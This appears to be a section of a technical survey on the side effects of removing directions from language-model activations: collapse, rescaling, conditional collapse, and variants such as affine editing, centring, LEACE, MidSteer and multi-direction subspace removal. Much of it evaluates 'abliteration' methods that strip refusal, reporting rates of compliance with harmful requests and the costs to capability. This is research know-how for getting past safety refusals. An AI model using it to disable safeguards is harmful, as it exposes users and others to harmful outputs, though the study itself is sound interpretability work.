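The next table gives the average index for a full-strength edit with the refusal direction. A reply counted as collapsed if it was at least 200 bytes long and a standard compression program shrank it to less than 20 per cent of its length. Normal prose of that length shrinks to between 40 and 60 per cent.

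| Model | Overlap | Index, ordinary prompts | Index, harmful prompts | Collapsed replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0% |
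| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 50% |

Half of Gemma-2-9B's replies degenerated, some into endless repetition of "Here". The tokens that the bias favoured most were fragments such as "AnchorStyles" and "EconPapers". Llama-3.2-3B had nearly the same overlap but did not collapse. A large overlap therefore isn't enough to cause collapse, and the bias also has to be large compared with the spread of the model's logits.

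Dang and Ngo place the threshold for collapse at an index of about 1. Across 144 combinations of model, type of edit and prompt sample, the index exceeded 1 in six, all from Gemma-2-9B. Those six had an average collapse rate of 49.8 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for the other 138. But a single model is weak evidence for a threshold, and its results at other strengths suggest that collapse sets in gradually. At three-quarters strength its index would be about 0.77, well below the threshold, yet 20 per cent of its replies collapsed, rising to 83 per cent at strength 1.25.

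The common mode accounts for only part of the change in ordinary text. After Dang and Ngo corrected the direction for it, the index on ordinary prompts fell to between 0.03 and 0.06 in every model, but the edit still rewrote between 26 and 71 per cent of ordinary answers. They counted an answer as rewritten if its text was less than 50 per cent similar to the original. In Qwen2.5-3B, the correction lowered the share of rewritten answers only from 67.5 to 62.8 per cent. Much of this rewriting probably happens because one changed word early in an answer changes the rest, as it does with refusals. The resulting answer is different but not necessarily worse.

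### Rescaling what remains

Normalisation strengthens the remaining features after ablation, even when none of them overlaps with the direction. Full ablation shortens an activation to √(1 − κ²) of its length, where κ is the cosine between the activation and the direction. The next normalisation then scales up everything left by a factor of 1/√(1 − κ²). The increase is 2 per cent at a cosine of 0.21, 11 per cent at 0.44 and 36 per cent at 0.68.

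At the last layer, this makes the logits larger, which makes no difference if the model always picks the top token. If it samples from its probabilities, as chatbots usually do, larger logits make likely tokens even more likely. A 36 per cent increase has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 1 to 0.73.

The rescaling can change what blocks inside the network compute. If a neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1, an input of 0.8 has no effect, but a 36 per cent increase raises that input to 1.09 and activates the neuron. Attention is more sensitive because its scores, which determine how much a token draws on each earlier token, come from multiplying two vectors that are both computed from the normalised stream. If both vectors grow by 36 per cent, the scores grow by 86 per cent. Two earlier tokens with scores of 2 and 1 normally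 get 73 and 27 per cent of the attention, but after the increase they get 87 and 13 per cent. Models that normalise the two vectors again before multiplying them avoid this change in attention.

The rescaling is mathematically certain, and the cosine determines its size. But these cosines come from the last layer and may be smaller in the middle of the network. It is unknown how much of the change in a model's behaviour comes from rescaling.

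### Inputs that later layers did not see in training

The formula that Khemais derived for an edited attention head and the MLP block in the same layer shows why the size of an edit matters. Let $r$ be the stream after attention, $\eta$ the vector that the edit removes from the head's output, and $g$ the normalisation and MLP block together. The MLP block's output then changes by

$$g(r-\eta) - g(r) = -Dg(r)\,\eta - R$$

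where $Dg(r)$ is the matrix of slopes of $g$ at $r$ and $R$ is a remainder. If the slopes don't change too abruptly, the size of the remainder is at most a constant times $\lVert\eta\rVert^2$.

For an example with ordinary numbers, let $g(r) = r^2$ and $r = 3$. Removing 0.5 from $r$ changes the output by −2.75. The slope at 3 is 6, so the first term gives −3, an error of 0.25. Removing 1 changes the output by −5, but the first term gives −6, an error of 1. Doubling the edit quadruples the error. The effect of a small edit on the next block is therefore fairly predictable, while the effect of a large edit is much harder to predict.

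A change to the residual stream can shrink or grow as it passes through later layers. Khemais shows that normalisation shrinks a change of a given size more when the stream has a larger norm, and this norm tends to grow with depth. But each matrix the change passes through can amplify it. The product of these shrinking and amplifying factors is not guaranteed to stay below 1, and Khemais leaves open whether a change usually grows or fades in a trained model.

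A common explanation for side effects is that ablation gives later layers inputs unlike any in their training, and that they process these inputs badly. This is more plausible for some directions than for others. In the toy example with the common mode, readings along the direction on ordinary text clustered around 4.8, so the later layers may never have received a reading of 0 during training. If the readings were already scattered around 0, however, an ablated activation resembles many that occurred in training.

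There is little direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs to later layers cause much of the damage in language models, so this remains a conjecture. Marshall and colleagues' recurrent model fits the explanation, since its activations showed that ablation was an unusually strong intervention. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction at all 80 layers reworded most responses but hardly changed the target behaviour. A random direction overlaps little with any particular feature, so removing it probably leaves activations close to where they were. Even a small change can decide between two tokens with nearly equal probabilities, so rewording alone doesn't show that later layers received unfamiliar inputs. The conjecture is also hard to test on its own, because removing a direction at every layer shrinks overlapping features, shifts activations on ordinary text and rescales the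 remaining components at the same time.

### A rule that loses one of its branches

Some side effects leave a model fluent but make it apply a rule in the wrong cases. Khemais calls one kind conditional collapse. Suppose a model looks up prices for customers, who may give either an item's name or its catalogue code. The model has to decode codes but not names. After conditional collapse, it treats every request the same way, either decoding plain names or looking up codes as if they were names.

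In the theory, the sign of a single score decides which branch the model takes. Take a plain request with a score of $g_A = 3$ and a coded request for the same item with a score of $g_B = -1$. An edit subtracts $q_A$ from the first score and $q_B$ from the second. Khemais proves that both requests end up with the average of the original scores if and only if

$$q_A + q_B = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_A - q_B = g_A - g_B$$

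Subtracting 2 and −2 meets both conditions. Both requests then score 1, so the model treats both as plain and predictably gets the coded one wrong by looking up the code as a name. Subtracting 3.5 and −0.5 also removes the whole difference between the requests, but unevenly. Both then score −0.5, so the model decodes both, including the plain one. Two edits that remove the same difference can therefore cause opposite errors.

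The proof assumes that each component adds its contribution along fixed directions, that removing one contribution leaves the others unchanged, and that the score is a linear function of the stream. The second assumption fails in real networks, because an MLP block recomputes its output when an edit changes the attention before it. The theory also covers only edits that delete chosen terms from particular heads or MLP blocks. Ablating a direction from the whole stream also removes whatever is written along that direction by components that such an edit would leave unchanged.

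Khemais tested the theory on five four-layer transformers with a vocabulary of ten tokens. They learned a version of the price task in which a marker showed whether the item was in plain or coded form. In one network, editing a single attention head made the model decode plain items as well as coded ones. It gave the predicted wrong answer to 93 per cent of plain requests and still answered 96.3 per cent of coded ones correctly. Extending the edit to the MLP block in the same layer reversed the error. The model then treated 97.7 per cent of coded requests as plain and answered 99.7 per cent of plain ones correctly. Only one of the five networks showed both failures, but a smaller network trained on a different task showed similar reversals.

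The two conditions are exact equalities, which a trained network almost never satisfies, so Khemais also derived a version with tolerances. This version guaranteed the predicted outcome in 10.0 per cent of 4,680 cases, but the outcome occurred in 44.5 per cent. Researchers therefore can't yet use the theory to predict reliably which edits will cause conditional collapse.

If this happens in chat models, it would be easy to misread. A test with equal numbers of plain and coded requests would show accuracy falling to about half, which looks like general damage, while a test with only plain requests might show no drop. After an edit, a chat model might also reply to everyone in English instead of in the user's language, and an English-only test would not reveal the change. This last example is conjecture, because the experiments used only tiny networks and synthetic tasks.

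## Variants designed to do less damage

Plain ablation sets every reading to 0, measures and subtracts along the same direction, and acts on every text. Most variants change one of these choices to disturb the model less. Removing several directions at once is instead meant to make the removal more complete, and it makes the damage harder to limit.

### Moving readings to a typical value

Marshall and colleagues replace zero with the average reading on prompts that don't show the behaviour. Their method, affine concept editing, changes the formula to

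$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\big(\hat{r}\cdot(x-\mu_{-})\big)$$

where $\mu_{-}$ is the average activation on those prompts. Take the toy stream with a common mode, in which the direction is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and ordinary texts average (0, 0, 10), a reading of 4.8. Plain ablation moved a neutral text at that average to (−2.88, −3.07, 7.70). The affine edit leaves it alone, because its reading is already 4.8. A positive review at (3, 4, 10) has a reading of 9.16, and the edit moves it to (0.38, 1.21, 7.91), which also has a reading of 4.8.

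If the direction is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of prompts, plain ablation gives both sets the same average. The affine edit does too, but it places that average at the original mean of the prompts without the behaviour. Real activations cluster there, whereas plain ablation may move both sets to a region where the model's activations rarely fall.

Marshall and colleagues then add a multiple α of the difference in means. An α of 0 matches the average for prompts without the behaviour, and an α of 1 matches the average for prompts with it. They wanted α, not the prompt, to determine what the model does. In Llama 3 8B they came closest to this at −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1, so matching the averages did not fully control the behaviour.

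The affine edit was meant to prevent a collapse seen in a recurrent model, RWKV v5. In the published example, plain ablation made this model output digits and fragments of words, while the affine edit produced fluent text. This is one reply from one model, so it shows that the affine edit can help but not how often. In tests, the affine edit could still produce nonsense when the layer was badly chosen.

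The only extra things this edit needs are a set of ordinary prompts and one stored number, the typical reading. We can also build the edit into the weights by orthogonalising every matrix that writes to the residual stream and adding a constant multiple of the direction to the embeddings. However, this gives every layer the same reading, and the typical reading probably changes with depth.

The edit also preserves only the average reading. Ordinary texts with readings of 3 and 6 both end up at 4.8, so later layers can't use the difference between those readings, just as under plain ablation.

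### Taking the common mode out of the direction

Dang and Ngo correct the direction instead of the target value. Their method, Centered Ablation, subtracts the direction's component along the common mode $\hat{\mu}$ and rescales what is left to length 1:

$$\hat{r}_c = \frac{\hat{r}-(\hat{r}\cdot\hat{\mu})\,\hat{\mu}}{\lVert \hat{r}-(\hat{r}\cdot\hat{\mu})\,\hat{\mu}\rVert}$$

The toy direction becomes (0.68, 0.73, 0). Ablating it leaves the neutral text at (0, 0, 10) and moves the positive review from (3, 4, 10) to (−0.40, 0.37, 10). The affine edit had lowered the review's third entry, which had nothing to do with sentiment, from 10 to 7.91.

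The centred direction has no overlap with the common mode, so the average reading on the ordinary prompts used to estimate it is essentially 0. However, the removal is incomplete. If the original overlap was ω, a fraction ω of the distance between the two averages (47 per cent in Gemma-2-9B) remains after the edit, all of it along the common mode. A linear classifier may therefore still distinguish the two sets.

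Dang and Ngo estimate the common mode from ordinary prompts only. When they used the average of both sets of prompts, which contains half the difference between them, centring removed the signal along with the common mode.

To compare the two corrections, Dang and Ngo applied both after the last layer. The table gives the share of 100 ordinary answers that each edit rewrote:

| Model | Overlap | Plain ablation | Offset | Centred direction |
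|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 59.2% | 60.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 30.2% | 29.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 35.2% | 41.0% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 67.5% | 55.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 87.5% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 45.8% | 72.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 44.2% | 71.7% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 73.2% | 72.2% | 32.8% |

Centring preserved 12 to 40 points more answers than plain ablation in the four models with the largest overlap, and made little difference in the others. In the last three models, it preserved 39 to 46 points more than the offset. The offset was better in Qwen2.5-3B and slightly better in Gemma-2-2B.

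The offset does worse at high overlap because texts contain different amounts of the common mode, and the offset corrects only for the average amount. A neutral text at (0, 0, 14) has a reading of 6.72. The offset lowers this to 4.8 by moving the text to (−1.15, −1.23, 13.08), which makes the text look slightly negative. Centring leaves the text unchanged.

This doesn't explain why the offset rewrote more answers than plain ablation in the two Llama models. One possible reason is that Dang and Ngo estimated the typical reading at the end of the prompt but used it for every generated token, where ordinary readings may differ.

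Both corrections cut collapse in Gemma-2-9B from 50 to 1 per cent of replies, but the offset still reduced the quality of that model's answers. A judge model rated the original answer better in 28 per cent of comparisons and the edited answer better in only 4.5 per cent. No other combination of model and edit showed a clear loss of quality.

The overlap is a useful check before choosing an edit, because a developer can compute it without generating any text. Across the eight models, it had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the number of answers that centring preserved. Within each model, the four emotion directions also ranked in exactly the order of their overlap. The experiments don't show whether centring helps as much in the middle of the network, where Marshall and colleagues make their edit.

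### Using the covariance of the data

Centring and the affine edit use only averages. *LEACE* also uses the covariance, which records how much each entry of the activations varies and how the entries vary together. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where δ is the difference in means, μ the average of all the activations and Σ their covariance matrix, here assumed to be invertible. The edit subtracts along δ, as plain ablation does, but measures how much to subtract along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. This is the discriminant direction, which separated the classes well in Dang and Ngo's experiments but had little effect when they ablated it. *LEACE* uses it only for measuring.

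A two-dimensional example, adapted from one in the paper, shows why this helps. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the topic, which is 1 for film reviews and −1 for restaurant reviews. The second entry is the topic plus the sentiment, where sentiment is 1 if positive and −1 if negative.

| Review | Activation | After plain ablation | After *LEACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, film | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
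| Negative, film | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Positive, restaurant | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Negative, restaurant | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | – | 2 | 1 |

The positive reviews average (0, 1) and the negative ones (0, −1), so the difference in means lies along the second axis. Plain ablation sets the second entry to 0, which also deletes the topic information in it. *LEACE* subtracts only the sentiment, which equals the second entry minus the first, so the topic stays in the second entry and the activations change half as much. After either edit, positive and negative reviews on the same topic become identical.

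Plain ablation is an orthogonal projection, which moves each point to the nearest point on a line perpendicular to the direction. In the example, this line is the horizontal axis. But to hide sentiment from linear classifiers, the edit only has to delete the vertical direction, and it doesn't matter which line the points land on. *LEACE* uses the line that keeps them closest to where they started, here the diagonal, and moves them there vertically. This projection is oblique because the points don't move at right angles to the line.

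*LEACE* proves that, of all the affine edits that prevent every linear classifier from detecting the concept, its edit makes the smallest average squared change. This holds even if changes in some dimensions count more than changes in others.

But a small average change to the activations doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. For example, a neuron that activates when the second entry exceeds 1.5 responds to positive film reviews before the edit and to nothing afterwards. Any ability that depends on this neuron is lost, and the squared change doesn't measure that loss.

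The average also covers only the kind of data used to compute the covariance. Suppose the model reads computer code and produces the activation (3, −2). Plain ablation changes the second entry from −2 to 0, but LEACE changes it to 3, a much larger change. Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique projection can lengthen a vector, as in Samanta and colleagues' proof about deleting one of two overlapping features.

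*LEACE* measured the effect on an unrelated task by removing gender from the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. A classifier predicted people's professions with 79.3 per cent accuracy before the edit and 77.3 per cent after it. The typical gap between how often it correctly identified men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Training a new profession classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent but widened the gap to 0.158. The guarantee that gender is undetectable applies to all biographies taken together, so differences can remain within a profession.

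A harder test was to remove information about part of speech, such as noun or verb, from every layer of seven language models. The table shows the prediction error of three of the models after the removal, in bits per byte (lower is better). The orthogonal method removes the same linear information, but without using the covariance or the constant term.

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
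|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| *LEACE* | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Orthogonal projection | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |
| Guessing from word frequency | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The gap between the two methods appeared in all seven models. It probably reflects damage to other features, since both methods hide part of speech from linear classifiers. Still, after the LEACE edit, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than if it had guessed from token frequencies. Language models evidently depend heavily on part of speech, so any edit that removes it will do some harm.

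*LEACE* also needs more computing resources than plain ablation. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has a covariance matrix of nearly 17 million entries, and the experiments used about four million tokens to fit the edits. In models with many layers, the researchers fit the edits layer by layer, because editing one layer changes the next layer's input. Storing the activations took up to 500 gigabytes, although they can be recomputed instead.

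Marshall and colleagues report that early trials with *LEACE* did not improve control over refusal and often made control worse. They give no figures, but the result suggests that the smallest edit to the activations may not be the best way to change the behaviour.

### When plain ablation is already optimal

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that plain ablation is a special case of *LEACE*. The two coincide when the activations have an average of zero, every entry has a variance of 1 and no two entries are correlated. The covariance matrix is then the identity, and the *LEACE* formula becomes

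$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta\cdot x}{\delta\cdot\delta} = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)$$

Real activations break the first condition because of the common mode. Dropping only that condition turns the formula into an affine edit that moves readings to the average of all the texts, instead of the average of those without the behaviour. This edit avoids one of plain ablation's assumptions, and *LEACE* avoids both.

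Gaintseva and colleagues also extend the formula to replace one concept with another. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the covariances of the activations with the presence of the old and new concepts. For one pair of concepts, the *MidSteer* edit is

$$x' = x + (c_2-c_1)\,\frac{c_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{c_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c_1}$$

The edit subtracts however much of the old concept is present and adds the same amount of the new one. If $c_2$ is zero, nothing replaces the old concept and the edit reduces to *LEACE*. Among affine edits that give the old concept the covariance of the new one, this edit has the smallest average squared change.

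The researchers used both methods to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator. A plain reflection, which is ablation at strength 2, also turned motorcycles into horses, because it reverses both positive and negative readings. *MidSteer* left the motorcycles almost unchanged. It also altered pictures of cows less, with a score of 23.9 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, compared with 42.7 for the reflection.

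One experiment on Llama 2 7B tested edits meant to replace toxicity with helpfulness. A judge scored the model's writing on four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics, from 0 to 10. The unedited model scored 8.46. At strength 5, the plain edit lowered this to 3.11, while a version that used the covariance scored 8.47 and *MidSteer* scored 8.48. At strength 3, all three scored about the same as the unedited model. Using the covariance therefore prevented damage from a very strong edit, but this is weak evidence that it would matter for ablation at strength 1.

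*MidSteer* needs examples of both concepts and the same covariance matrix as *LEACE*, which the researchers estimated from 50,000 samples. It has no useful effect at a layer where the activations have no linear relation to the old concept.

### Keeping the length, or leaving some texts alone

A norm-preserving edit ablates the direction and then stretches the result back to the activation's original length. If $x_{\perp}$ is the ablated activation, the edit is

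$$x' = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert x_{\perp}\rVert}\,x_{\perp}$$

In the earlier example, ablating sentiment from (3, 1, 2) left (1.44, −1.08, 2) and shortened the activation from 3.74 to 2.69. Multiplying by 1.39 restores the original length and gives (2.00, −1.50, 2.78), which still has a sentiment reading of 0.

Stretching the shortened activation back to its original length doesn't prevent the rescaling that normalisation causes, because a block that normalises its input receives the same vector either way. The correction changes how much influence later blocks have. If a later block adds a vector of length 1, that vector is 37 per cent as long as the shortened activation but 27 per cent as long as the original, so without the correction each later block has more influence than it did in training. Applying the correction after the last block has no effect on the logits, because no later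 block adds anything. A weight edit can't reproduce the correction exactly, because the stretching factor depends on the text.

Conditional edits, which Dang and Ngo mention as a separate family, use a detector to decide when to act:

$$x' = x - g(x)\,\hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)$$

where $g(x)$ is 1 if the detector finds the target behaviour and 0 otherwise. Texts that don't trigger the detector come out exactly as before, which none of the other variants guarantees.

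If the edit is applied only when a detector finds the target behaviour, its side effects depend on the detector's accuracy. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 texts show the behaviour, and the detector flags 90 of them but also 5 per cent of the rest. The edit then affects 495 ordinary texts instead of 9,900 and misses 10 of its targets. Most of the texts it changes are still ordinary. A fixed change to the output matrices can't include such a condition, so a conditional edit has to run alongside the model. It also doesn't protect ordinary abilities that the model needs while showing the target behaviour, because the edit is active then.

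### Removing several directions

Some behaviours survive the removal of any one direction. The obvious extension is to remove a subspace spanned by several directions $\hat{v}_1,\dots,\hat{v}_k$:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat{v}_i\,(\hat{v}_i\cdot x)$$

The directions must be perpendicular to one another, because otherwise removing one can restore a component along another that was already removed. For example, ablating (1, 0, 0) from (3, 1, 2) gives (0, 1, 2). Ablating (0.6, 0.8, 0) from that gives (−0.48, 0.36, 2), which has a component along (1, 0, 0) again.

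Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe refusal as a cone of directions instead of a single one. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few vectors in which no weight is negative. Their method, as Winninger (2026) explains in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, trains the directions for three goals at once: removing them should stop refusal, adding them should cause it, and removing them should barely change the model's output on harmless prompts, as measured by KL divergence. This training is slow, especially for reasoning models with long chains of thought.

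Winninger's alternative takes seconds. It trains a non-linear classifier to tell harmful prompts from similar harmless ones, then calculates the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest at each prompt. The main axes of these directions form the subspace to remove. Each axis has an eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the output varies along it. The edit removes the first axis fully and the others in proportion to their eigenvalues, so eigenvalues of 10, 4 and 1 would give strengths of 1, 0.4 and 0.1. Removing the later axes only partially is meant to spare other abilities.

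Removing one such direction from Qwen3-8B led it to comply with 20 per cent of harmful requests. Removing three raised this to 62 per cent, and removing five raised it to 73 per cent. Two other ways of finding several directions also had more effect with five than with one, though the increases were smaller. Removing up to ten random directions did not change how often Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B refused, so the number of dimensions removed can't explain the increase in compliance. It may partly explain the increase in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, where removing random directions raised compliance from 22 to 45 per cent.

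This is good evidence that one direction isn't always enough, but weaker evidence that the others represent refusal. When Winninger added the directions to Qwen3-8B's activations, the first caused refusals. The second caused some refusals but soon made the text incoherent, and the other three had little or no effect. Removing the later directions without the first also had much less effect. The classifier learned to recognise harmful prompts, so the later directions may reflect different kinds of perceived harm. Zhao and colleagues found that perceived harm varies more than refusal does.

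Winninger suggests that larger models use more dimensions for complex behaviours. Within the Qwen3 family, removing one direction had less effect on the larger models. But removing the difference in means alone made Qwen2.5-7B comply with 65 per cent of requests, and Qwen3-8B, which is almost the same size, with only 7 per cent. Something other than size must explain that gap, perhaps the training that makes Qwen3 a reasoning model.

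Winninger checked for damage by running the edited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and letting them reason before answering. Scores were mostly stable, and Qwen3-8B kept its score as more directions were removed. Qwen3-14B's score dropped, which Winninger can't explain. The edit also worked worst on this model, with compliance reaching only 19 per cent after five directions were removed. The edit therefore seems to have removed something the model needed for the exam without removing most of its refusals.

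One reason to expect more damage from removing a larger subspace is geometric. A feature with a cosine of 0.3 to a single removed direction keeps 91 per cent of its reading, but it keeps only 55 per cent if it has that cosine to each of five mutually perpendicular directions and all five are fully removed. Directions chosen for their link to one behaviour are more likely than random ones to overlap with the same related features.

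Removing more dimensions than necessary can also give misleading results about the model. *LEACE* compared its own edit with the repeated classifiers of *Null It Out* on BERT. Twenty rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding part of speech, while *LEACE* needed to remove only 17 to hide it. The older method affected predictions most at layer 6 and *LEACE* at layer 11, so a researcher using only the older method would have reached a different conclusion about where BERT relies on part of speech.

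### The variants compared

| Variant | What it changes | What it guarantees | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ablation | – | Every reading is 0 | Can move ordinary text far from its usual activations |
| Affine edit | Moves readings to the ordinary average instead of 0 | The average ordinary activation stays where it was | Still changes texts with more or less of the common mode than average |
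| Centred direction | Removes the common mode from the direction | The average reading on ordinary text is about 0 | Leaves part of the difference between the two sets |
| *LEACE* | Uses the covariance to decide how much to subtract | Linear classifiers can't detect the concept, with the least average squared change | Needs much more data and can make large changes to unfamiliar texts |
| *MidSteer* | Replaces the concept with another | The least average squared change for that replacement | Needs the covariance and examples of both concepts |
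| Norm-preserving edit | Restores the activation's length | The length is unchanged | Doesn't prevent rescaling by the next normalisation |
| Conditional edit | Acts only when a detector fires | Other texts are unchanged | Depends on the detector and needs extra code at run time |
| Subspace removal | Removes several directions | At full strength, every reading in the subspace is 0 | Overlaps with more features |

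## Measured effects on knowledge, reasoning and fluency

To find out what an ablation costs, researchers usually give the original and the edited model the same standard tests and compare the scores. Studies of refusal have mostly relied on four:

| Test | Subject | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | Choose an answer |
| ARC | School science | Choose an answer |
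| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | Choose the most plausible continuation |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems with several steps | Write out a solution ending in a number |

The first three tests are multiple-choice, so the testing software can usually read the model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. In GSM8K, the model has to write several sentences of working. It gets no marks for a question if it makes one wrong step or gives the correct answer in a format the software doesn't recognise.

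### The 2024 baseline

Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 of their chat models before and after weight orthogonalisation. For the largest model in each family, the scores changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag (400 questions) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.6 | −0.7 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
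| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +0.8 |

Averaged across all 13 models, MMLU fell by 0.5 points, ARC by 0.3 and GSM8K by 0.8, while HellaSwag rose in some models and fell in others, with no average change. In 11 of the models, every score except TruthfulQA stayed within the 99 per cent confidence interval of the original. The other two were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. All 13 models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

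A score can stay within the interval even if the edit did some damage. On GSM8K, the interval extends up to about 3.5 points either way, so a real loss of two or three points could go unnoticed in any one model. The GSM8K score fell in 10 of the 13 models, which suggests a small real loss. But if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

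Multiple-choice scores reveal little about fluency, so Arditi and colleagues also measured cross-entropy loss on running text. They compared ablation with activation addition in reverse, subtracting the whole difference in means at one layer. The table gives the average change in loss across the 13 models:

| Text | Ablation | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and similar text | +0.004 | +0.160 |
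| Instructions with ready-made answers | +0.010 | +0.093 |
| The original model's own answers | +0.023 | +0.313 |

A rise of 0.023 in loss lowers the typical probability of each token by about 2 per cent, and a rise of 0.313 lowers it by 27 per cent. Subtraction does more damage because it moves every activation by the same distance. This brings activations on harmful prompts close to those on harmless prompts, but it also pushes activations on harmless prompts far outside their usual range. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to stop refusing raised the loss on the model's own earlier answers by 0.078, compared with 0.018 for ablation and 0.246 for subtraction.

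The loss on a model's own answers is a sensitive measure, because each token in them was the original model's most likely one, and almost any change to the model will make those tokens less likely. Ablation raised this loss in all 13 models. The rise was largest in Yi 34B (0.068) and third largest in Qwen 7B (0.036), the two models that also lost points on the tests.

The KL divergence at the first token of the answer, which the researchers used when choosing a direction, did not predict this. It was 0.069 in both models. It was higher in Llama 2 13B, at 0.092, yet that model's MMLU score did not change and its GSM8K score fell by only 0.3 points.

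### One large drop

These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and one team edited all of them in the same way. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four public tools for removing refusal on 16 chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For half of these models, Young recorded only whether each tool would run. Changes in test scores are available for just three models and three tools.

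Two of the three tools work in a single pass: they estimate a direction and edit the weights once. The third searches through many versions of the edit for one that leaves few refusals and a small KL divergence at the first token. The table shows how each edit changed the GSM8K score:

| Model | Original score | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B | Search-based tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | −0.99 | −0.23 | −4.47 |
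| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | −0.91 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.89 | +1.51 | −0.38 | −18.81 |
| Average | – | −0.13 | −0.28 | −7.81 |

The drop of 18.81 points, about a quarter of the original score, was measured in one model, Yi, after it was edited with the search-based tool. The same edit lowered Yi's MMLU and HellaSwag scores by only about 1.5 points each.

The average GSM8K change of −0.13 points understates tool A's effect, because a gain on Yi offset losses on the other two models. Ignoring sign, the average change was 1.1 points. The standard error of a GSM8K score was about 1.3 points, so these results can't show which single-pass tool does less harm.

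Young tested all the models, original and edited, with their weights rounded to 8 bits in the same way to save memory. The rounding is therefore unlikely to explain a large drop in only one model, though the scores might differ at full precision. A more serious problem is that Young counted the remaining refusals only for the search-based tool. The single-pass tools may have preserved the models' abilities partly by removing less of the refusal behavior.

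### Newer models

Young's 2026 study covers ten models, eight of which have 22 to 32 billion parameters. The latest was released in August 2026. The study uses harder tests, keeping GSM8K and adding MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and HumanEval and MBPP, in which the model writes short Python programs. For the 42 main edited models, the change in average score across the five tests ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. At most 0.6 per cent of any model's replies were empty, repetitive or unreadable, a much smaller effect than the collapse Dang and Ngo observed in Gemma-2-9B.

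Some of these edits left most refusals in place, and one had no useful effect on refusal. A small drop in test scores is therefore not always evidence that an edit removed refusal without harming other abilities, since scores can hardly fall when the edit changes very little.

The largest losses were in programming. Young's software fitted one edit to OLMo-2-32B by optimisation instead of projecting out a direction, and this edit lowered MBPP by 13.2 points. Young found larger losses in a control experiment on the four models that normalise each block's output. In this experiment, Young corrected one direction-based method to stop the removed direction from leaking back into the residual stream. The correction made the removal more effective in all four models, but the corrected edit lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores by 9.7 points on MMLU-Pro, 10.4 on IFEval, 33.6 on MBPP and 53.0 on HumanEval.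 It lowered OLMo-2-32B's average by 8.1 points, mostly because programming scores fell. In the other two models, no test fell by more than 8 points.

First-token KL divergence would not have revealed these failures. Both corrected edits were within the limit Young had set for it, and across 56 edited models its correlation with the change in test scores was −0.03. A measure based on whole answers correlated more strongly with the change in scores, at −0.48. To calculate it, Young took the original models' answers to 350 harmless prompts and measured how much less likely each edited model made them, per token. This is the same quantity as the rise in loss on a model's own answers, which had identified Yi 34B and Qwen 7B in the 2024 data.

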